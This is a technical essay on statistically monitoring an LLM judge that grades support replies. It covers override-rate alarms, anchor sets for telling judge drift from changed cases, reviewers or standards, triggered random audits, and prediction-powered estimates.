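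Yu and colleagues recommend rotation, so that no one person reviews too much of an agent's code, but they did not test it. Rotation can also change the override rate when the judge has not changed. If a fresh team replaces a jaded one on 1 March, for example, overrides may jump that week. Replacing one reviewer at a time, on a regular schedule, keeps the average level of experience roughly constant. Compulsory breaks have less support than might be expected. The mammogram experts found no more cancers after a break but raised more false alarms, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting such experts choose how long their sessions last.

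The evidence for cutting the number of requests is stronger, though mostly indirect. It includes Ancker and colleagues' finding about repeated reminders and Anthropic's report that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are rarer and take more thought, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure errors caught. Too many requests can also lead people to turn them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

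Fewer inspections normally mean fewer overrides and slower detection, but a higher catch rate can make up for this. At the testers' early rate of 17%, 59 inspections produce as many overrides as 200 inspections at 5%. The 59 inspections are the better choice if the team still picks them at random and the reviewers stay fresh. The team can check whether reviewers are staying fresh by planting errors.

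## Telling a changed judge from changed cases, reviewers or standards

Suppose the team picks cases at random, its reviewers stay fresh, and overrides still rise from two a week to four. The CUSUM raises an alarm, but the count doesn't tell the supervisor what to fix. Any of these events could have caused the rise:

- The judge changed. The supplier released a new model version, or a colleague edited the prompt, and the judge now passes replies that promise refunds the policy doesn't allow.
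- The cases changed. The company started selling abroad, and the judge is often wrong about customs charges.
- The reviewers changed. A new colleague joined the team and overrides verdicts that the others would let stand.
- The standard changed. Managers decided that an accurate reply should fail if it blames the customer, but nobody told the judge.

In the override formula, a worse judge and harder cases both raise the error rate $e$. A stricter reviewer raises $c$ or $f$ but doesn't change $e$. A new standard raises $e$ without changing any verdicts, because some verdicts that used to be right are now wrong. Rolling back the model would help only if the judge had changed.

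### Li's anchor method

Li developed anchors for a similar problem. A company tracks the quality of its product with a judge's scores, the scores fall, and nobody knows whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a fixed group of cases that people have labelled. This is the anchor set.
2. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth live case, the software picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again.
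3. The software compares the judge's score $y$ with the human label $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales the gap to $g = (y - h + 1)/2$, which also lies between 0 and 1.
4. An e-process tests whether the average gap still equals its starting value $q_0$. One bet multiplies its money by $1 + \lambda(g - q_0)$ at each re-scoring and grows if the judge becomes more lenient. Another uses $1 + \lambda(q_0 - g)$ and grows if the judge becomes stricter. The stake $\lambda$ depends only on earlier gaps.
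5. A separate e-process looks for a fall in the live scores, and a rule compares the two alarm times. The rule blames the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the live alarm or within $W$ cases after it. It also blames the judge if only the anchor alarm goes off. Otherwise, a live alarm means the product got worse.

The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the average gap must come from the judge. The rule allows the extra $W$ cases because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, which may set off the live alarm first.

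### A new model version and a stricter prompt

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 cases, with any change coming after case 300. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07. The table shows how often the anchors revealed the switch.

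| Anchors | Re-scoring | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 live cases | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | One per 8 live cases | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | One per 5 live cases | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With 200 anchors, detection took a median of about 500 live cases on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or roughly 100 to 110 re-scorings. The rule never attributed the effect of the new judge version to the product, partly because the live monitor detects only falling scores and the new version was more lenient.

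In a harder test, Li used a stricter prompt that told the original model to choose the lower score when in doubt. This reduced average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, which also set off the live alarm. With 200 anchors and $W = 300$, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. With $W = 50$, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 on TL;DR.

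In half of those runs, Li had also made the product worse, but "judge" still counted as the correct answer. A team that fixes its judge after such an alarm should therefore check the product again.

Re-scoring too rarely can mislead a team as well as delay it. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and re-scored 50 anchors at the slow rate, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

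Li also ran two other detectors on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary 5% test after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of stable HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of stable TL;DR streams. Li describes this test as the usual industry practice. A Page–Hinkley test, calibrated on 60 extra stable streams, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% but detected the new model version in only 8% and 40% of runs. The e-process raised false alarms on 3% of streams in both datasets and detected the new version in 97% and 83% of runs. (The 97% is two runs short of the table's 60 out of 60, probably because this comparison leaves out alarms that came before the change.)

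A team can use its own override chart in place of Li's live monitor. An alarm from the anchors can then easily come first, because the judge can re-score 200 anchors in an afternoon, while overrides take about five weeks to reveal a doubled error rate. Re-scoring the anchors every week would add only 2% to the running example's 10,000 verdicts.

### Anchors for a team with few labels

A set of 200 anchors requires four months of audit labels at 50 a month. But the team can reuse them and build the set from cases it has already audited.

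Li's results also don't show that 50 anchors are too few, because the smallest set was also re-scored least often. In the 900 cases after the change, the judge re-scored about 45 anchors in that condition and about 180 in the best one. More frequent re-scoring might have made the small set sufficient, and it requires more model time rather than more human labels.

The size of the anchor set matters more in the running example because the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a new version repeats all of the old one's mistakes and adds as many new ones, so that 2% of verdicts flip from right to wrong. The team would see at least one flipped verdict 98% of the time with 200 anchors, but only 64% of the time with 50. A single flip proves that something changed only if the judge always gives the same answer to the same case. If it reverses itself on 1% of repeats, 200 anchors will produce two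 flips on average even when nothing has changed. The team would then need about six flips to be confident that the judge had changed, and would see that many only about 55% of the time after the error rate doubled. Scoring each anchor several times and taking the majority verdict removes much of this noise.

A team can check whether the judge has changed without human labels by comparing its scores with its own past scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this approach on Brazilian practice essays marked from 0 to 1,000. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in each pair the average score shifted by between 19 and 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human marks, which requires labels, was less sensitive.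 With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time.

These were single comparisons between known versions. A team that re-scores every week to catch unannounced changes still needs a sequential test.

A team that stores its cases and verdicts can also run the current judge on, say, 2,000 old cases. If the error rate on them has risen from 2% to 4%, at least 40 verdicts must have changed. People then need to label only the changed verdicts, because the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. Forty labels fit within one month's audit budget, although a judge that often reverses itself would require more. The team has to save the old verdicts in advance because the old model may become unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's twelve judges did during the study.

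### Changes that an average conceals

Li's e-process tracks the average gap, so it can miss a change that makes the judge stricter on some cases and more lenient on others. If a new version adds four wrong approvals and four wrong blocks, the average gap does not change. A team with a yes-or-no judge should count changed verdicts in each direction separately.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found this kind of cancellation in a real upgrade. They scored machine-learning research proposals with old and new versions of three open-weight models. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43). The average over the whole pool moved by only 0.11, which could have been chance.

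An upgrade of Mistral Small failed in a different way. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Its scores were more lenient on average, but correcting the average would not have helped because the scores no longer separated good proposals from bad.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a team adopts a new version of the judge. They suggest that the team first check whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, and reject the judge if they have. Next, the team compares how the old and new versions rank the cases, and re-scores old cases if the ranking has changed by more than it does when one version scores the same cases twice. If only the average score has moved, the team adjusts the scale. Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the two later upgrades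 on which the check gave sensible results are better evidence for it than the original three.

The choice of anchors also affects the measured shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 on anchors that included deliberately clean and deliberately flawed proposals, nearly three times its shift on the wider pool. Anchors drawn from random audits would avoid this exaggeration, but few of them would be difficult cases.

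### An unchanged judge facing new cases

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard when its cases change. Anchors can't reveal this kind of drift, because the fixed judge gives the same verdicts on the same old cases.

Overrides of live cases can. Suppose a tenth of the running example's cases now concern customs charges, and the judge gets 22% of those wrong but still only 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is

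$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 22\% = 4\%.$$

Overrides double while results on the anchors stay flat. Splitting the overrides by kind of case traces the increase to customs cases. After five weeks, the team expects about 11 overrides among 100 inspected customs cases and 9 among 900 familiar ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Kleinkop and colleagues used 600 German–English conversations from online shops, with human ratings from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. A judge scored streams of 500 conversation turns, and after the 214th the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human ratings in the stream. Software re-tuned the judge's prompt on a fixed schedule that included turns 163 and 265, so between those turns the judge stayed the same while its cases changed.

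The effect could be large. In one set-up, a stronger model rewrote the scoring rubric using recent human ratings. On one type of stream, the judge's median error rose from 0.37 points in the 51 turns before the change to 0.66 in the 51 turns after. Re-scoring anchors during that time would not have revealed this increase.

The original, untuned prompt seems to have improved over the same turns. Its error, calculated from the reported percentages, fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.6. The tuned judge had probably become specialised in the earlier cases, as Kleinkop and colleagues also suggest, though they did not establish the cause. Teams that feed overrides back into a judge's prompt may therefore find that the judge performs worse on later cases.

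By the end of the streams, later re-tuning had brought the errors of all twelve combinations of judge model and tuning method back below those of the untuned prompt, though for most the margin was smaller than before the change. In the set-up described above, re-tuning whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the fixed schedule.

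That trigger relied on an immediate, correct human rating for every turn. At 50 audit labels a month, collecting 20 labels takes about twelve days. Even after the running example's error rate has doubled, a set of 20 labels will contain no errors 44% of the time.

If overrides rise while results on the anchor cases stay flat, the judge may still have changed. For example, a new version may handle customs questions badly, and the anchors may not include any. If the old version is still available, the team can run it on the new cases. If it makes the same mistakes, the rise came from the cases, not the new version.

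### Graders who revise their criteria

An official change of standard is easy to date because somebody announces it, but informal changes are harder to notice. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns.

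These changes happened within sessions of no more than 40 minutes. Nine people are too few to estimate how common such "criteria drift" is, but later papers treat it as a real possibility. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool built on the premise that people discover their criteria by looking at outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether graders really change their standards or merely react to the outputs in front of them. If they react to the outputs, replacing the model that writes the support replies could also shift the reviewers' standard.

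Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for changes over a longer period. They asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea, and participants didn't know it would come back.

The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), which is weaker evidence of drift than the paper's title suggests. Individual ratings were so noisy that one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change was likely to be real. Random noise like this makes a shift in overrides harder to detect but doesn't look like one, whereas a shared change in standards does.

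The repeated idea still worked as a control. The researchers had tuned their system to the first round of ratings, and its new ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. After they subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, the improvement disappeared.

People's standards may also depend on how often they see errors. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and to object to innocuous requests when unethical ones became rare. Warning people or paying them to resist did not prevent such shifts. If a judge improves, its reviewers might similarly start to override verdicts they used to accept, so overrides would fall by less than errors.

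This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments suggesting that feedback largely determines which of the two occurs. People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target. Without feedback, people tend to widen the category in classification tasks, but in several search tasks their threshold hardly moved. Reviewers of an automated judge seldom learn whether an override was right, so they seem more likely to widen a category slightly than to narrow it. The change may be too small to matter, since *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports only small effects.

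Any change in standards makes anchors unreliable, as Li acknowledges. If managers change the refund policy and nobody updates the judge or the anchor labels, the judge still agrees with the labels and the anchors show no problem. If someone updates the judge but not the labels, the anchors raise a false alarm about a judge that is now correct.

The remedy is to have people relabel some of the old cases without seeing the earlier labels or the judge's verdicts. Relabeling fifty cases would take a month's audit budget. If the changed labels mostly involve one rule and go in one direction, the standard has probably moved. Changes scattered across rules and in both directions look more like ordinary noise.

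### Comparing reviewers on the same verdicts

If the override rate rises when a reviewer joins or leaves, the team can first calculate the rate for only the people who were there both before and after the rise. If their rate is steady, the change in staff probably explains the rise. With two overrides a week split among several people, this comparison takes a long time, so it helps to have the reviewers check some of the same verdicts.

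Exam boards have the same difficulty with strict and lenient markers. Many use a statistical method called the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) and *Rating the Raters* (2026) both describe. The model estimates a marker's severity separately from the quality of the work. For an override, which is a yes-or-no decision, it can be simplified to

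$$\ln\frac{P_{nj}}{1-P_{nj}} = b_n + s_j.$$

$P_{nj}$ is the chance that reviewer $j$ overrides verdict $n$, $b_n$ measures how objectionable the verdict is, and $s_j$ measures how strict the reviewer is. If reviewers A and B independently check the same verdict, then

$$\frac{P(\text{only B overrides})}{P(\text{only A overrides})} = e^{\,s_B - s_A}.$$

The term $b_n$ has cancelled, so the comparison doesn't depend on how bad the judge is or how hard the cases are.

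For example, suppose reviewers A and B check the same 80 disputed verdicts and disagree on 24, with only B overriding in 18 cases and only A in 6. B's odds of overriding any given verdict are then about three times A's. Two equally strict reviewers would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. The verdicts both reviewers check should include many doubtful ones, because two people will rarely disagree on 80 randomly chosen verdicts from a judge with a 2% error rate.

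The model gives each reviewer a single number for strictness, so it can't separate strictness from skill. A stricter reviewer overrides more verdicts, both right and wrong, whereas a more skilful one catches more errors without adding false overrides. To tell them apart, the team needs reviewers to check the same set of verdicts whose correct answers the team already knows, such as planted errors.

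Comparing reviewers with each other also fails if they all change together. The team then has to show reviewers verdicts they reviewed months ago, preferably ones they won't remember. If they override fewer clear errors than before, they have probably become tired or habituated. If they change their minds even when they have plenty of time, the standard has probably changed.

### Which signals move

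The easiest checks come first. The team can look up release dates, prompt edits and staff changes in minutes, and re-scoring the anchors takes no human labels. Splitting overrides by kind of case needs only a good log, while shared reviews and new labels take people's time. The table assumes that only one thing has changed. A company that releases a new model in the same week as a new refund policy will struggle to separate their effects, so it should stagger such changes where it can.

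| Cause | Overrides of live cases | Judge's verdicts on anchors | Override rate on familiar kinds of case | Reviewers checking the same old verdicts | New, careful labels on old cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | Usually change | Change, if the anchors include the affected kinds of case | Usually changes | No change | No change |
| New kinds of case | Rise if the new cases are harder, fall if they are easier | No change | No change | No change | No change |
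| A reviewer joins or leaves | Rise or fall | No change | Rises or falls | The newcomer differs from the others | No change |
| All reviewers tire or habituate | Usually fall | No change | Usually falls | All override fewer errors than before | No change |
| New standard | Usually change | No change until someone updates the judge | Changes where the new standard applies | All change their decisions in a similar way | Change in a consistent direction |

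## Using overrides to trigger random audits

If reviewers stay consistent, overrides reveal a sudden doubling of the judge's error rate in about five weeks, but they can't show whether the judge or the reviewers changed. Random audits measure the judge directly, but they detect changes slowly at 50 labels a month. A team can use both by treating a rise in overrides as a reason to audit.

### A provisional alarm, then a burst of labels

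In the first stage of this design, the supervisor runs a CUSUM of overrides every week. An alarm starts the second stage, in which people label a random sample of the judge's recent verdicts over a week or two, until the labels confirm or dismiss the alarm. The sample must come from all recent verdicts, including those nobody inspected, and the labellers should not see what the judge decided.

The betting test described earlier suits the burst of random audits. Each audited error doubles the bettor's money, and each correct verdict shrinks it by about 2%. Confirming that the judge's error rate has risen from 2% to 4% takes about 380 labels on average. At six minutes per label, the pace of the essay graders in the RAND study, that is 38 hours of work.

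The team also needs a rule for dismissing an alarm. Wald's lower boundary, which was no use for endless monitoring, makes sense here because the burst ends once the team decides whether the error rate has doubled. If the team dismisses the alarm when the bettor is down to 20 cents, the chance of dismissing a real doubling is at most 20%. By Wald's approximations, the burst takes about 270 labels on average if the error rate has doubled and about 220 if it hasn't. After a wrong dismissal, overrides stay high, so another alarm will probably follow within a month or so.

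Because the audit filters out false alarms, the override chart can be more sensitive. With the alarm level at four instead of five, the CUSUM detects a doubling in 4.2 weeks and raises a false alarm every 88 weeks on average. The audit would confirm at most one in 20 of these false alarms, so a false confirmation would occur by chance less than once in thirty years.

The old error rate may be an uncertain baseline for the burst. A year of audits at 50 labels a month finds about 12 errors, which is compatible with a true rate between 1% and 3.5%. Testing against a limit the team chooses in advance, such as 2%, is easier. The audit then shows whether the judge is worse than the team will accept, though not when that began. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes similar sequential tests, which ignore changes in the data unless performance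 gets substantially worse.

A fall in overrides should also trigger a burst of random audits. If overrides halve but the audit still finds 2% of verdicts wrong, the reviewers are probably missing more errors.

### When overrides stay silent

The table compares three ways to use 600 labels a year. It assumes that the team has already saved enough labels for a burst, and that the audit bet starts when the judge gets worse.

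| Use of the labels | Doubling to 4%, overrides rise | Doubling to 4%, overrides don't rise | Jump to 20%, overrides don't rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 every month | 7½ months | 7½ months | 2 weeks |
| All saved for bursts | 6 weeks | Only after a false alarm | Only after a false alarm |
| 20 every month, 30 saved | 6 weeks | 19 months | 6 weeks |

A monthly CUSUM of audited errors would shorten detection time from seven and a half months to about four, but it would raise a false alarm about every two years. The two-stage design is still faster when overrides rise.

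Using overrides to trigger audits fails when overrides don't increase as the judge gets worse. Reviewers may tire and override less, or the new errors may fall among routine cases that few people open. A team that saved all its labels for triggered audits would then find the problem only after a false alarm, which takes 20 months on average.

Continuing a minimum number of random audits, with or without an alarm, protects against this. Twenty labels a month are far too few to detect a doubling quickly, but if a fifth of all verdicts were wrong, the bettor would need only about 27 labels. The minimum is therefore useful for catching large failures that reviewers miss. Saving 30 labels a month also provides enough for the bursts, because about 600 accumulate between false alarms, though the first 380 take just over a year to collect.

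*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) takes a similar view of overrides in fields such as fraud detection, where it can take months to learn whether a decision was right. It groups override frequency with complaints and escalations as signals that appear days to weeks after a model gets worse. These signals also can't distinguish a worse model from a change in policy, season or staffing. When they disagree, the paper recommends getting quick labels for a sample of recent decisions, which is what the burst does.

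That verdict on overrides is based on reasoning, because the experiments tested three other kinds of signal. But the experiments support a minimum of audits. On a dataset of 590,540 online transactions, monitoring without labels missed a simulated change to which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions looked the same as before.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that clinicians' checks are sporadic, and that patients may already have suffered by the time anyone notices a decline in performance. Formal tests have stated error rates, which a regulator can examine and another team can reproduce.

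Dolin and colleagues' proposal also works in stages. Software first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen on clinical grounds. The hospital then looks for the patients most affected and collects labels from them. The proposal leaves out LLMs and describes the shortage of labels as an open problem at every stage. The first test has the same weakness as an override alarm, because if it misses a change, nobody runs the second.

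### Averaging and multiplying the evidence

A team may want to combine its evidence from overrides and audits. The bettor's money when the betting stops is an e-value, a number that averages at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true.

Suppose the team fixes a date in advance and starts a bet on overrides that day. After three weeks, each with four overrides among 200 inspected verdicts, the bet is worth about 10.5 dollars. Over the same period, 100 random audit labels have revealed five errors, so the audit bet is worth about 4.5 dollars, and neither bet has reached 20 dollars.

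$$\text{average} = \frac{10.5+4.5}{2} = 7.5, \qquad \text{product} = 10.5 \times 4.5 \approx 47.$$

The product would raise an alarm and the average would not. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that averaging is always valid, however strongly the two e-values depend on each other. The reason is simple: if each is worth at most one dollar on average, so is their mean. Multiplying requires the e-values to be independent, or to come in a sequence in which each one is a fair bet given the earlier results. Ramdas and colleagues write the second condition as

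$$E[B_k \mid B_1,\dots,B_{k-1}] \le 1,$$

where $B_k$ is the $k$-th e-value.

As an extreme example of what goes wrong otherwise, suppose a bet pays 20 dollars one time in 20 and nothing the rest of the time, so it is worth one dollar on average. Multiplying the result by itself gives 400 dollars one time in 20, which raises the average to 20 dollars even though nobody has learned anything new. Averaging the result with itself leaves the average at one dollar.

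In the two-stage design, the audit bet is fair whatever the overrides were, as long as people draw new cases at random after the alarm. The team can then multiply the results of the two stages, unless it adds the overridden cases to the audit sample. The CUSUM's sum can't go into the product either, because it uses the starting week that looks best in hindsight.

Averaging is safer and requires little extra data. If only one bet is growing, it has to reach 40 dollars instead of 20, which takes about 90 extra audit labels or 180 extra inspected verdicts.

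If the team watches the average continuously and stops when it likes, each bet must also be fair given everything the supervisor can see, as Choe and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. They simulated a bet that is fair to an observer who sees only how each new observation compares with earlier ones. When they used the raw data to choose the stopping time, stopping at the first run of five zeros, the bet was worth 1.39 dollars on average instead of at most one. Their correction makes such bets safe to average but weakens the evidence. The simple bets on overrides and audit labels don't need this correction if both samples are random and independent.

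The harder problem is that the two bets test different hypotheses. The audit bet tests the judge's error rate, whereas the override bet also depends on the reviewers. If a stricter reviewer caused the extra overrides, the 10.5 dollars from the override bet are not evidence about the judge. Multiplying the two bets would then be misleading, even though the audit bet would need to reach only 1.9 dollars, after about 80 labels instead of 380. Averaging has the same problem, since a strict enough reviewer could push the average past 20 without any audited errors. A combined figure is useful as a general alarm that either the judge or its reviewers have changed. To confirm that the judge has got worse, the team should use the audit labels alone.

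### Cheap scores from a second model

Another way to reduce the 380 labels is to have a second model check the judge's verdicts. Its opinions are cheap enough to collect for all 10,000 verdicts a week, but they may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human labels to remove the bias. Let $F$ be 1 if the second model thinks a verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for a human labeller. The estimated error rate is

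$$\hat e = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j}_{\text{all verdicts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - F_i)}_{\text{labelled verdicts}}.$$

For example, suppose the second model flags 5% of all verdicts. In a random sample of 200 verdicts that people label, it flags 6% and they find 4% wrong. The estimated error rate is 5% + 4% − 6% = 3%. This is lower than 4% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged verdicts than the full set.

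A steady bias does no harm, because a model that flags too many verdicts does so in both terms and the excess cancels. But the labelled verdicts must be a random sample. Overrides can't serve as that sample, since people choose which verdicts to override.

The benefit of the second model depends on how closely its opinions follow the human labels. Suppose it flags half of the judge's errors and 2% of the judge's correct verdicts. If the judge's error rate is 4%, the formula above gives a slightly noisier estimate than the human labels alone. Giving the second model's opinions less weight fixes this. With the best weight, about one half here, the number of labels needed is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $F$ and $Y$. In this example $\rho$ is 0.48, so the team needs about 23% fewer labels.

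*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a checking model that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed. The second model in the example is about as accurate as the judge, so people would still have to do most of the audit.

The right weight is also hard to estimate from a few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates when trying to estimate it does more harm than good. For normally distributed data, trying helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.14 for 50 labels and 0.24 for 20. Rare errors don't follow a normal distribution, and a month's 50 labels may contain only one error, so a careful team would want a wider margin. The paper also shows that using the same labels to choose the weight and estimate the error rate tends to make the estimate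 look more precise than it is. The team can avoid this by setting the weight from earlier months' labels.

### Prediction-powered monitoring

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, extend the idea to bets that anyone can check at any time. Let $m(Y)$ be the factor by which an ordinary bet multiplies the money after a human label $Y$. People label verdict $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The new factor is

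$$M_i = m(F_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,\big[m(Y_i) - m(F_i)\big].$$

An unlabelled verdict counts as the second model's prediction. A labelled verdict counts as that prediction plus a correction, which is weighted more heavily when labels are rare. On average the corrections cancel the second model's mistakes, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. The team can retrain the second model as labels arrive, as long as each prediction uses only past data.

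Csillag and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts types of forest cover, with labels for about 0.5% of cases. As they gradually corrupted the data, the prediction-powered bet raised an alarm much sooner than a bet that used only the same labels. A third bet, which used the machine predictions without correcting them, raised an alarm soonest, but it did so before the model had passed the permitted error rate.

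*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain for a small language model answering questions. Each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone and at about step 500 with the prediction-powered method. It came at step 450 with a better checking model, GPT-4.1, and a weight that adapted to past data. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a team that insisted on 5% would wait longer.

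Rare labels limit how much the bettor can stake. Suppose people label 1% of verdicts, and the bettor stakes 0.02% of its money on "wrong" for each verdict, at fair odds for an error rate of 2%. If the second model flags a verdict and a human label shows that the verdict was right, the correction wipes out 99% of the money. A larger stake could take the bettor's money below zero, which would break the guarantee. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same restriction. Under Csillag and colleagues' limit on stakes, the team would need about 150 labels to confirm a doubling, even if the second model predicted every human label perfectly. At 50 labels a month, that takes three months.

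### Even or selective labelling

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found little benefit in labeling more of the cases where the second model is least certain and weighting to correct for the selection. They reran an earlier method, which set each case's chance of getting a label half by uncertainty and half at a constant rate, on a post-election survey. A constant rate alone gave slightly narrower confidence intervals, and it did about as well or better on two other real datasets and a synthetic one.

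A poor estimate of uncertainty can explain part of this, because a case that seemed safe but turns out wrong gets a very large weight. Sfyraki and Wang also analysed a method that learns its labelling rate over time without looking at the current case. It settles on the highest constant rate that the budget allows.

Other results favour selection. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports average savings of 22.9% over even sampling on a range of benchmarks. But a benchmark is a fixed pool of questions, while a monitor must handle new kinds of case, for which its uncertainty estimates may be wrong. For 20 labels a month, even sampling is the sensible default. A team that does select should follow a rule in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) and fix the labelling probabilities and the stake before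 seeing the next label.

### Netflix's 300 labels a week

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes how Netflix, with a much larger budget, uses a judge to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. During a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, the system evaluated hundreds of thousands of explanations a week.

Each week the team sampled about 300 explanations, favouring newer titles because it expected drift there first. It kept the same proportions of explanations that had passed at once, passed after revision or been dropped, so that the weeks were comparable. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority decided the correct label.

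The team then scored the judge and each rater against the majority. One measure was the share of bad explanations that they rejected. On every measure $M$, the judge had to satisfy

$$M(\text{judge}) \ge \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(\text{raters})).$$

If three raters score 96%, 92% and 88%, their standard deviation is four points and the judge needs at least 84% to pass. The band widens when people disagree more, so a week of difficult cases doesn't count against the judge. But careless raters also widen it. If the raters score 96%, 88% and 80%, the judge passes with 72%. A standard deviation from three people is also very imprecise, and the rule doesn't limit the chance of a false alert over many weeks.

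Reviewers found several kinds of problems even though the judge stayed within the band. Some explanations were acceptable or not depending on how confidently they were worded. Others compared two stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. Some met every required criterion but read oddly. When a problem recurred, Netflix's writing experts changed the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

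With 300 random labels a week, the team in the running example could confirm a doubling in about nine days and would hardly need overrides as an alarm. It would still benefit from reading the cases, because an audit that records only whether the judge was right or wrong would miss problems like these.

### Keeping tuning and testing apart

Overrides can also improve a judge, for instance as examples in its prompt. The team then can't test the new version on the same cases. The judge may get all of them right because it was given the answers, and still make as many mistakes as before on new cases.

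Even new overrides can mislead after retuning. Suppose reviewers in the running example inspect four wrong verdicts a week. In two, the judge misapplies the refund policy, and reviewers catch 90% of these errors. In the other two, it overlooks a rude tone, and reviewers catch only 10%. That makes two overrides a week, nearly all about refunds. Retuning the judge on these overrides might remove every refund error but add two tone errors a week. Overrides would then fall from 2 to 0.4 a week, while the number of errors stayed the same.

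A random audit after each retuning would avoid this mistake. Retuning also makes the old override baseline obsolete, and collecting 20 overrides for a new one takes ten weeks at the old rate. A team that retunes every month will never have a usable baseline, so it should compare audit results with a fixed limit instead.

The same labels can be used to test the judge and to tune it, as long as testing comes first. Netflix tests the judge on each week's labels and then adds them to the tuning pool. A team can treat overrides the same way, counting each one in the CUSUM before anyone uses the case to change the prompt. Anchor sets and planted errors should stay out of tuning altogether, because the team needs to reuse them for testing.
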